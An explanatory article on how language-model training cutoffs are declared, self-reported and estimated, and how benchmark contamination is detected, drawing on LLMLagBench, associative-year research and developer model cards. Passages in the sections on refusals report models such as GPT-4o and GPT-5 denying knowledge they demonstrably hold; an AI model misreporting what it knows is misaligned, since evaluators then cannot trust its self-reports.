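# Dating what a language model saw: training cutoffs and benchmark contamination

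## What is a training cutoff, and what counts as contamination?

A training cutoff is the date at which a language model's training data ends. Benchmark contamination occurs when that data includes items from a test later used to evaluate the model, near-copies of those items, or text that reveals their answers. Any test that appeared before the cutoff may be in the data, and a model trained on the answers can score well without the skill the test is meant to measure.

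The coding test SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to tell skill from memory. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers, in which a model has to repair real faults in open-source software. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and later abandoned it, stating in February 2026 that it "is increasingly contaminated". *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97.00% by September 1, 2026. The faults and their repairs are on public websites, so any model with a cutoff in 2025 or 2026 may have seen them in training. A score of 97% could reflect either skill at repairing software or memory of the repairs, and in most cases nobody outside the developer can inspect the training data to check.

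### Pretraining, post-training and their end dates

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it. This produces a base model, which continues a text fluently but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, to reason, and to refuse some requests. This stage uses less data than pretraining, and the data is often newer. It consists of sample conversations, people's ratings of competing answers, and exercises that a program can grade.

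NVIDIA describes the training sequence in its model card (a developer's technical summary) for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which it released on August 11, 2026. NVIDIA pretrained the model on more than 20 trillion tokens. It then fine-tuned the model on machine-written examples of code, science, tool use and other tasks. After that, it used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. The pretraining data ends in September 2025, and the post-training data ends eight months later, in May 2026.

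The September date is the latest of several. NVIDIA dates its main English web crawl to April 8, 2025 and its multilingual crawl to May 1, while supplementary crawls of the English web and GitHub run to the end of September or start of October. A German news story from July 2025 therefore came before the declared end of pretraining data but after the crawl that supplied most of the German text. NVIDIA also states in the card that it collected training data until December 2025, which matches neither of its two cutoffs.

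### Declared, self-reported and effective cutoffs

The declared cutoff is the date when the developer says the training data ends. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that developers publish it to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee a clean split between training and test data. The declared date may also cover only pretraining, in which case later user ratings can add a small amount of newer information to the model.

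The self-reported cutoff is the date a model gives when asked for its training cutoff. It sometimes matches the declared cutoff. For example, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave October 2023, the same date as in OpenAI's documentation.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia or a tax code, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. In the paper's example, a user wants tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, but the model matches the 2022 tax code most closely. One model can therefore have many effective cutoffs, and Cheng and colleagues found that these are often far from the advertised date.

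A model whose weights no longer change after release cannot have learned from text written later, so the release date is an upper bound on every other date. To rely on this bound, an evaluator has to test a fixed version of the model with web search switched off, and has to know the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Willison (2026) reproduces a passage from one of Anthropic's system prompts that describes events in June and July 2026 and states that they fall after Claude's training cutoff. A tester who asked about those events through the Claude app, unaware of the prompt, would date the training data too late. Weights can also change, and Google (2026), which gives January 2025 as the cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro, warns that it may update models periodically after that.

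Paleka and colleagues suggest treating an event as unseen only if it happened at least a few months after the declared cutoff. They also observe that cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, so adding this margin soon amounts to using the release date itself.

### What developers declare

Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for many of its models. The April 2026 version of its *Models overview* defines the "training data cutoff" as the end of the full range of training data, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. The two dates are five months apart for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and were six months apart for Sonnet 4.5 according to figures Anthropic gave in October 2025. A likely reason for such gaps is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the last months before any cutoff are thinly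 covered.

For more recent models, the published dates no longer show a gap. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page lists May 2026 in both rows, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists June 2026 in both, for a model released on September 1. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave one date for each current model and referred readers to the company's Transparency Hub for both dates. The summaries of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 that Anthropic (2026) published there describe the kinds of training data but omit the dates.

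Other developers report cutoffs differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a single knowledge cutoff, exact to the day. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card lists a date, with the caveat that the model's knowledge may stop fourteen months earlier in some domains. Mistral, a French developer, gave no explicit cutoff when Paleka and colleagues wrote in 2025.

| Developer | Model | Declared date or dates |
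|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Training data July 2025; reliable knowledge January 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Training data July 2025; reliable knowledge February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Training data January 2026; reliable knowledge August 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Both May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Both June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Knowledge June 2026 |
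| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Knowledge April 30, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Knowledge March 2026; January 2025 in some domains |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Pretraining data September 2025; post-training data May 2026 |

A developer's own pages can give different cutoffs for the same model. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that Sonnet 4.6 was trained on data up to August 2025. The company's technical documentation gives August 2025 as the date of reliable knowledge and January 2026 as the end of the training data. For Haiku 4.5, the documentation gives a training data cutoff of July 2025, whereas Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* gives February 2025 for public internet data.

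Opus 5's declared cutoff is May 2026 on both counts, but Anthropic says in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure document for the European market, that it acquired some of the data as late as July 2026, the month it released the model. Both statements can be true, because a crawler that visits a website in July mostly collects text from earlier months and years, and Anthropic also trains on physical texts, which may be decades old when it acquires them. Still, the data acquired in July could include a test question that appeared online in June. Anyone checking for contamination therefore has to use the July date, although May is adequate for judging how current the model's answers are.

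### Forms of contamination

In the simplest form of contamination, a training document contains a test question and its answer word for word. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that a base model reproduced nearly all of one coding test, including a typing error in the original.

A near-copy keeps the substance of an item but changes its wording, layout or language, so filters that search for identical strings miss it. Excluding a source also does not keep out copies published on other sites. RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text, excludes wikipedia.org, but Cheng and colleagues found Wikipedia articles in it that other sites had republished.

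Derived text is new material that a person or model has written from a test item, such as a worked solution, a discussion, or a batch of similar questions. NVIDIA lists a synthetic pretraining set of 6.7 billion tokens that two other models generated from many benchmarks, including the science test GPQA and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. NVIDIA also reports Nemotron's scores on MMLU-Pro and on a portion of GPQA. It says the seed material came from training splits, the portions of a benchmark set aside for learning, so the entry is not evidence that test questions were used. But the same procedure applied to test questions would produce contamination that a search for the original wording could not find.

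Later news can reveal the answer to a forecasting question even if the question itself appears nowhere in the training data. Suppose a researcher tests forecasting by asking a model, as if it were September 2024, who will win that year's Nobel Peace Prize. The committee announced in October that Nihon Hidankyo had won. Any model with even one newspaper report of the announcement in its training data has the answer, so the date of the event matters, regardless of when the researcher wrote the question.

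Developers can also raise a score by tuning a model towards a benchmark without showing it the test items. They write similar exercises, train the model on the answer format, or guess what the marking program rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases in which the test items themselves entered training. The paper compares results on 89 coding tasks with results on versions in which other researchers had changed the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper interprets the drops as a sign of fitting to familiar tasks. However, the drops do not show which practice caused them, because a model that had memorised the originals would also do worse on the changed versions, and the altered tasks may simply be harder.

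Contamination depends on what is in the training data, whether or not it affects the model's score. A test item can appear somewhere in 20 trillion training tokens without leaving a trace the model can use. Leakage is the narrower term for information about an answer that reached the model through training and raised its score.

### Token probability and perplexity

Several methods of detection rest on numbers that a language model computes whenever it processes text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Take the opening "The match ended in" and the continuation "a narrow defeat", and treat each word as one token. The probabilities here are invented:

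| Token | Probability, given everything before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| narrow | 0.125 | −2.079 |
| defeat | 0.25 | −1.386 |

The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the three, 1/64. Products of this sort shrink towards zero as a text gets longer, so researchers add logarithms instead. The log-probabilities sum to −4.159, an average of −1.386 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average with its sign reversed:

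perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of the N log-probabilities )

In the example, the perplexity is exp(1.386), or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If it had been trained on this sentence many times, it might assign the tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the perplexity would drop to about 1.16. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a text that the model predicts with certainty.

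Text that was in the training data is therefore expected to have low perplexity, but so is a cliché, a legal formula or a very simple sentence that was not in the data. Perplexity values are also not comparable between models. Cheng and colleagues compare monthly versions of the same articles, rescale each model's results from 0 to 1, and look only at the month with the lowest value.

### From behaviour to a date, and from a date to contamination

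An auditor without access to the training data has to infer a cutoff date from the model's behaviour, then use that date to judge whether a test could have been in the data. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, has a reliable knowledge cutoff of August 2025 and a training data cutoff of January 2026. A coding problem that first appeared in October 2025 falls between the two, so the model may have been trained on it. But an estimate based on what the model knows well would tend to land near August, where its knowledge begins to thin, and an auditor using that date would treat the problem as uncontaminated.

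Even a correct cutoff date does not settle whether a benchmark item is contaminated. An item published before the cutoff could have been in the training data, but was not necessarily included, and a question published after it may be a reworded version of an old exam question. If the cutoff is inferred, errors in the date add to this uncertainty because they can put items on the wrong side of it.

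## Can a model say when its training ended?

The simplest way to date a model's training data is to ask the model when its training ended. The answers are often wrong, and usually too early. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) recorded the self-reported cutoffs of 35 models in *LLMLagBench*, a benchmark that dates training data with questions about news events. Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year earlier than the November 2024 cutoff declared by its developer, xAI. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*, a page for users of its cloud service, also lists November 2024.

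GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, gave September 2021 as its training cutoff. That is 33 months before the cutoff OpenAI reports, which is June 2024 in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and June 1, 2024 on its *gpt-oss-120b* page for developers. Pęzik and colleagues instead list the declared cutoff as July 2024.

Of the 35 models, 23 had a declared cutoff. Six of these gave the declared month, and the other 17 all gave an earlier date. Early errors are dangerous in an audit because they can hide contamination. An auditor who relied on GPT-OSS-120B's answer would wrongly rule out contamination for every test published in 2022 or 2023.

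Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained GPT-OSS-120B to be very cautious about what it claims to know, or that the model cannot assess the extent of its training data. Another possibility is that later models picked up the September 2021 date from web pages that quote ChatGPT's answers, since that is the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model.

### Cutoffs supplied by the system prompt

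Sometimes a model only repeats a date that its developer put in the system prompt. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a poster writing on OpenAI's behalf confirmed that the company adds a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to GPT-4o mini's system message. The poster said that without this sentence, the model can't identify its cutoff and makes more mistakes about the past year's events.

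The supplied date can be wrong. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, another forum user, dmarkin, reported that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024 and cited its system prompt as the source. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page lists the cutoff as August 31, 2025. A second user in the thread got the model to give news up to June 2025 without web search, and a third reproduced the wrong answer.

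A correct answer is therefore also weak evidence of when training ended. If the model copied the date from its developer's instructions, the answer adds nothing to the developer's declaration.

An evaluator can also ask a model about one fact at a time and record whether it claims to know the answer. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) uses these claims to estimate a "model-identified cutoff", the last quarter in which the share of facts that the model claims to know stays above half its 2015–2020 level. The paper estimates the actual cutoff separately, from the accuracy of the model's answers. If the claims continue for several quarters after accuracy has fallen, the model is claiming knowledge that it doesn't have.

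### The declarative and associative current year

A model's choice of verb tense can also indicate when its training ended. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares the year a model states with the year its verb tense implies.

The declarative current year is the year a model gives when prompted for it directly. The researchers used ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is" for base models and "As of today, what is the year?" for models that follow instructions. They took the model's most probable answer to each prompt, averaged the ten answers and rounded to a whole year. This differs slightly from a self-reported cutoff because the prompts are about the current year, not when training ended.

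The researchers found the associative current year by giving the model an unfinished sentence, "In [year] there", and measuring the probabilities of the next word. "Was" or "were" should be more likely after "In 1960 there", and "is", "are" or "will" should be more likely after "In 2040 there". The associative current year is the first year for which the combined probability of "is", "are" and "will" exceeds that of "was" and "were". Present and future verbs count together because English often uses the present tense for scheduled events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

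With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Prompt | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| In 2022 there | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| In 2023 there | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| In 2024 there | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The past tense is more likely for 2022 and less likely for 2023, so the associative current year is 2023. The remaining probability in each row belongs to other words. In the models the researchers tested, the five verbs accounted for more than 90% of the total on average.

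### Accuracy on 13 base models

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the associative year of 13 base models and compared it with the end of each model's pretraining data. The average error was 0.85 years, or about ten months. A finer version of the test, with the prompt "In [year] [month] there", had an average error of 0.75 years. Estimates based on the perplexity of monthly Wikipedia versions were off by 2.71 years on average. Results for seven of the models were:

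| Base model | End of training data | Associative year | Month version | Perplexity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | September 2020 | 2020 | January 2021 | March 2020 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 | January 2020 |
| OLMo-7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 | January 2023 | February or March 2020 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 | June 2019 |
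| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 | October 2018 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 | September 2018 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 | May 2019 |

The month version put OLMo2-7B's cutoff five years too late, which accounts for more than half of the total error across the 13 models. The average error for the other twelve was less than five months. But an auditor testing a model with an unknown cutoff could not tell from the month estimate alone whether that estimate was accurate.

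Cheng and colleagues designed the perplexity method to find the effective cutoff for one resource, not the end of all the training data, so the comparison with it is not exact. When they applied the method to New York Times articles instead, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, the date of the last web crawl in the training data of the models they tested. Part of the 2.71 years is therefore a real difference between the two kinds of cutoff.

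The associative year also tends to be early. It matched the calendar year of the cutoff for four of the 13 models, fell before it for eight and after it for one. The sample is narrow, with only five different cutoffs among the 13 models, the latest in December 2023, and no model larger than 20 billion parameters.

The result holds across several wordings. The shift from past to present and future tense appeared with six other templates and in twelve sentences where the verb comes before the year, such as "The party was fun in 2023" and "The party is fun in 2023".

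Prompts that relied on the model's knowledge of events worked much worse. Given the prompt "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", OLMo2 models still favored the past tense, although the models' training data ended in 2023 and the games took place in 2026. When asked about the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as who hosted the last World Cup or won the last Nobel Prize, the base models gave an answer that was current in 2023 for 4% of prompts and a real but outdated one for 81%. The fine-tuned models refused to answer 54% of the time and gave a current answer 25% of the time.

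### Where the two years come from

OLMo2's training data is public, so van Adrichem and colleagues could look for the source of each year. OLMo2 was pretrained first on a large body of web text and then on a smaller, higher-quality selection. The researchers sampled the data from both stages, counted how often each year appeared with each verb tense, and applied the definition of the associative year to the counts.

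Counts of the exact phrase "In [year] there" gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The models' associative year also moved later, from 2021 to 2023 for OLMo2-1B and from 2022 to 2024 for OLMo2-7B, and then stayed roughly constant through post-training.

People write about a year in the future tense before it arrives and in the past tense once it is over, so mentions of years in the training data change from mostly past tense to mostly future tense near the cutoff. This may also explain why the estimates tend to be early. If the training data contains little text from its final months, most mentions of the final year were written before it began, in the future tense.

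The year a model gives as its cutoff comes from supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which the model learns from sample conversations. Before that step, OLMo2-1B's answers to ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards it answered 2023 every time, which was both its cutoff year and the most common year in the fine-tuning data.

To separate the effect of the years in that data from the effect of learning to follow instructions, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-1B again on altered data. In one version, they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the examples. The model then consistently answered 2021. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers consistent, but the model answered 2023 only when the years were left in the data.

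The two years also depend on different processes inside the model. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers found a single direction in the model's internal activity, at the last token of the year, that controlled the choice of tense. When they replaced its value with the value from a prompt about another year, the predicted tense usually changed to fit that year. They found no comparable location for the declarative year, and the parts of the network that mattered varied with the wording of the question.

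### Changing one year without the other

In a further experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues shifted all the years in the fine-tuning data by a constant. Adding 200, for example, turned 2023 into 2223. They trained eight models in this way, each with a different shift:

| Target year | Declarative year after fine-tuning | Associative year after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 |
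| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 |

The declarative year matched the target in seven models and missed by one year in the eighth. The associative year matched in only one. The paper concludes that the associative year resists fine-tuning. This is clearly true for shifts into the past, but for shifts of 6, 18 and 35 years into the future, the associative year moved most or all of the way. Fine-tuning on newer text might therefore move the associative year of an ordinary chat model too, although shifting every year uniformly is a much stronger intervention than a normal update.

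Stating the year in the system prompt had a more one-sided effect. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-1B with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The model's declarative year matched the target in 94.6% of the 351 cases, and its associative year in 1.7%. The roughly six associative matches are weak evidence of any effect, because the associative year always fell between 2019 and 2030 and some targets were bound to coincide with it.

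Results were mixed for newer models. When the system prompt included the target year, Qwen3.5-4B's declarative year was right 100% of the time and its associative year 0.6% of the time. For the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 100% and 53.3%. A system prompt can therefore substantially change the associative year of some models, so an auditor should run the test without one.

Someone with access to the weights can change either year without changing the other. Directly editing the weights of OLMo2-1B brought its associative year to within six years of each of the eight targets, while its declarative year stayed at 2022 or 2023. A developer who wanted to disguise a cutoff could in principle do the same.

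### Use in an audit

A stated date is poor evidence of a cutoff because one sentence in a system prompt can change it. The associative year is harder to change by accident, but an auditor needs token probabilities to measure it, and some developers do not provide them. xAI states in its documentation, updated in September 2026, that models from Grok 4.20 onwards silently ignore requests for these probabilities. An auditor could instead estimate them by sending the same prompt many times and counting the verbs, but a chat service may add its own instructions, and the published accuracy figures are for base models.

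The associative year is also too coarse for many audit decisions. Both versions of the test have an average error larger than the five months between Claude Sonnet 4.6's two declared dates. Since the associative year forms mainly in pretraining, the test would probably also miss items that entered through newer post-training data, such as Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's.

The test is more useful for catching large discrepancies. If a developer declares a cutoff in 2023 and the associative year is 2026, the auditor has good reason to ask for an explanation. A one-year difference is much weaker evidence, since OLMo2-7B showed a difference that size with no undisclosed data.

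## What do questions about dated events reveal?

A model without web access can reliably describe an unpredictable event only if its training data includes text written after the event. A tester can therefore ask about hundreds of news events in date order and look for the point where correct answers stop. LLMLagBench, the benchmark in which Pęzik and colleagues recorded models' self-reported cutoffs, mainly tests models this way.

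### How LLMLagBench works

Pęzik and colleagues collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by topic. They selected stories that ten outlets, on average, had covered. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then drafted about 8,400 questions and answers from articles on eleven British and American news sites. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven per week.

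They kept a question only if nobody could have answered it accurately before the news appeared. For example, they accepted a question about the victim of a shooting outside a New York hotel in December 2024 (Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare). They rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, because the date is the same every year, and one from April 2022 about the winner of the 2021 Grand National, because that news was already a year old. Some guessable questions remained, such as which of two players won a tennis semi-final.

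The prompt tells the model to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3 then compares the answer with the reference answer and gives it 0 for no overlap, 1 for a partial match or 2 for a full match. In a separate pass, it marks refusals and evasive answers. The researchers compared its scores with those of two people on 500 questions and found Cohen's kappa values of 0.81 and 0.83. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect agreement.

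### Changepoint detection

The scores for single questions jump between 0 and 2, so Pęzik and colleagues use an algorithm to find the dates at which the average shifts. This is called changepoint detection, and their algorithm is PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time. It divides the series into segments and looks for the division with the lowest cost. For shifts in an average, the usual cost is:

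cost = sum of squared differences between each score and its segment's average + penalty × number of breaks

The penalty is necessary because every extra break lets the averages fit the scores more closely. Without it, the algorithm could put every score in its own segment.

Suppose a model scores 1.5 in each of six months and 0.2 in each of the next six. With no break, the average is 0.85 and every score is 0.65 away from it, so the total squared error is 12 × 0.65², or 5.07. With a break after the sixth month, every score equals its segment's average, so the error is zero and only the penalty for the break remains. The algorithm therefore reports a break if the penalty is below 5.07.

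A long series has too many possible divisions to check one by one. PELT finds the best division up to each date by building on the best divisions of shorter stretches, and it discards break dates that can no longer be part of the best division.

The algorithm can also report a break when scores decline gradually. If a model's monthly scores fall steadily from 1.5 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, the squared error is 1.43 without a break and 0.35 with a break in the middle. Adding a penalty of 1 for the break brings the total to 1.35, which is still below 1.43, so the algorithm reports a break halfway through the decline. With a penalty of 2, it reports none. Pęzik and colleagues do not say what penalty they used.

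### Results for 35 models

Pęzik and colleagues found between zero and three breaks in each model. Results for seven of them were:

| Model | Breaks | Average score before the first break | Refusals after the last break | Declared cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 | 77% | November 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25 | 95% | March 2025 |
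| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2023 | 0.72 | 32% | June 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 | 46% | August 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | January 2024 | 0.36 | 13% | August 2024 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | 1.46 | 99% | October 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021, April 2022 | 1.40 | 54% | September 2021 |

Grok 4 is the clearest case. Its scores stayed high for events from 2021 until late 2024, then fell sharply within about two months, close to the declared cutoff. The test estimated the cutoff far more accurately than the model's own answer did.

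Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 on questions about events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues compare the second break with a declared cutoff of January 2025, but Anthropic has also given March 2025 as the end of the training data. The model scored zero on questions about February and March 2025 on the leaderboard by Pęzik and colleagues, so an auditor who relied on those scores would have missed the last two months of training data.

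GPT-OSS-120B's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 on questions about events from nine months before its declared cutoff onward. The model still tried to answer two-thirds of these later questions, and it gave many wrong answers about events it had probably never seen.

Of the 23 models with a declared cutoff, 17 had their last break before the declared month, three in the same month and three after it. The median break came three months before the declared cutoff. As with self-reported cutoffs, most of the errors make the cutoff look earlier than it was, which can hide contamination.

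GPT-3.5 Turbo is an exception. OpenAI's declared cutoff is September 2021, but the model averaged between 0.71 and 1.11 on questions about each month from January to April 2022, then dropped to 0.18 in May. Its training data evidently included some material from after the declared cutoff. Testing a model on dated events can therefore reveal that a declared cutoff is too early, which is the most important error to catch in a contamination audit.

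### Newer models and the final months of training data

In August 2026, the most recent model on Pęzik and colleagues' leaderboard was Mistral Large 2512, released in December 2025. Their questions stopped in October 2025. Anthropic dates Claude Opus 4.7's training data to January 2026, so that model could know about every event in the benchmark and show no drop. To date a current model, a tester would need questions about events in 2026.

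The leaderboard does include three major models from the second half of 2025. Their average scores for selected months show how differently knowledge can end:

| Model | Declared cutoff | June 2024 | Aug. 2024 | Oct. 2024 | Dec. 2024 | Feb. 2025 | April 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.71 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
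| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge ended abruptly, and the algorithm placed the break in December 2024, one month before the declared cutoff. Opus 4.5's knowledge faded over several months, and its last break was in January 2025, seven months before its training data ended. Thin coverage of the months just before the cutoff probably explains much of the gap.

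Small models are harder to date because they remember few events from any period. Google declares the same cutoff for both Gemma 3 models in the first table, but the break for the model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) came four months before the last break for the 27-billion-parameter model. The smaller model averaged 0.33 for December 2024, after its declared cutoff, but only 0.14 for March 2021. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averaged 0.04 overall, and the algorithm found no break.

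### Refusals and outdated answers

A refusal lowers the average score just as ignorance does. Pęzik and colleagues therefore count refusals separately, but the count doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

GPT-4o's average fell from 0.97 for October 2023 to 0.07 for November, immediately after its declared cutoff, and it refused 99% of later questions. This looks like a clear cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o's training data could include later events. It answered that it had no information about events from November 2023 onwards, but when the system prompt stated that its cutoff was in November, it gave information about the November 15 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, which had become public only on November 8. This one answer is not conclusive, because a planned summit is easier to guess than a death or an accident, but it shows why a sharp drop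 may reflect training to refuse instead of the end of the data.

A tester can reduce this problem by requiring an answer. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* does so with multiple-choice questions about dated economic facts. GPT-5 chose the correct value for 61% of the facts that it denied knowing in a separate prompt, so it did know many of them. Its accuracy on these facts was 75% for the period in which it had demonstrable knowledge and 33% afterwards, close to the 27% expected from guessing.

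Pęzik and colleagues argue that PELT can find the break whether a model refuses or answers wrongly, because both produce a drop that the algorithm can detect. They compared Mistral Small 3.2 with PLLuM, a version of it with further pretraining. Mistral Small attempted only 15 questions about 2025 and got them all wrong, while PLLuM often guessed. But if refusals cause the drop, PELT finds the date from which the model refuses to answer, which may be earlier than the end of its training data.

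A model can also give an outdated answer when it knows the newer one. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests what models know about Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025. Most models that knew about the reform still gave the old answer to a plainly worded question, but gave the new answer when the question named the reform. Something similar may explain the outdated answers that van Adrichem and colleagues got to questions about recurring events. LLMLagBench is less exposed to this problem because most of its questions name a specific event.

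### Sports results and financial data

CutoffBench, another public benchmark, uses sports results and financial data. Pęzik and colleagues describe it as an automated test that marks each answer right or wrong and uses a threshold to determine a single cutoff date. New results and prices appear on a regular schedule, so such a test is easier to keep up to date than one with hand-picked news questions.

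A single cutoff date can hide a partial loss of knowledge, and the date depends on the threshold the tester chooses. In LLMLagBench, Claude Sonnet 4's average score falls from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, then to 0.05 in December 2024. A threshold at half the initial score (0.63) would put the cutoff in December 2024, while a threshold at 80% (1.00) would put it in February 2023.

Many financial figures are also easier to guess than they seem, because they barely change from month to month. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* covers 2,226 facts from 1999 to 2026, including inflation, stock prices and Federal Reserve decisions. For 47% of the numerical facts, a model could choose the right option by repeating the previous month's value, so the paper excludes those facts from its measure of knowledge. Interest rates stayed unchanged in 78% of months. The paper calculates accuracy separately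 for increases, decreases and unchanged rates, then averages the three, so a model that always answers "unchanged" scores only one-third.

The estimated cutoff can shift by years depending on the kind of fact tested. On these economic questions, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. On LLMLagBench's news questions, the breaks in its performance came in February and September 2023, closer to its declared cutoff of December 2023. News stories often repeat the same event in many forms, whereas a particular month-end stock price may appear in few texts. An auditor who relied on the economic test would overlook more than two years of training data.

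### Two breaks in one model

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's two breaks reflect different stages of training. Anthropic may have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a smaller selection of newer text. This is plausible because developers use data with different end dates at different stages. The model's monthly scores were also higher for late 2024 than for the spring of that year, which would fit an uneven addition of newer data.

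But this explanation is not enough, because 13 of the 35 models, from nine developers, had a break in the same month, February 2023. So many developers are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training that month. A shared cause is more likely, such as harder questions from March 2023 onwards or a change in the web data that many developers use.

The questions vary in difficulty from month to month. Most models on the leaderboard by Pęzik and colleagues, including models with cutoffs years later, scored lower for August 2021 than for the months around it. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 1.69 for July, 1.14 for August and 1.61 for September. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 1.46 for February 2023 to 0.68 for March, then recovered to 1.36 by May. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.86 for both February and March, so a model could learn the answers to the March questions, but those questions were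 probably about less familiar events.

The amount of news text available for training may also change over time. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) tested models on about 31,500 forecasting questions generated from daily news between 2020 and 2024. Accuracy fell over the period by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice questions. The decline was unexpectedly smooth, although it accelerated around September 2021 in all the models. Dai and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more text about earlier periods and that some news sites have blocked the programs that collect training data. Either could produce a break in accuracy well before a model's training data ends.

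An auditor can partly control for months with harder questions by giving the same questions to a capable model with a much later cutoff. If both models score poorly for a month, the questions are probably hard. If only the audited model scores poorly, the cause is more likely to be in that model or its training data.

### Correct answers as a lower bound

A correct answer is stronger evidence of when a model's training data ends than a wrong one. A model that fails to name the victim of a shooting on December 4, 2024 may never have seen the story, may have forgotten it or may have refused to answer. If it names Brian Thompson without web search or help from the prompt, it is very unlikely to have guessed, and its training data must extend to at least that date.

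For Claude Opus 4.5, this gives a better estimate than the last break. The benchmark has about 30 questions per month, so an average of 0.46 for April 2025 amounts to about seven fully correct answers. If even one of them was correct and could not have been a guess, the training data runs at least into April, three months after the break.

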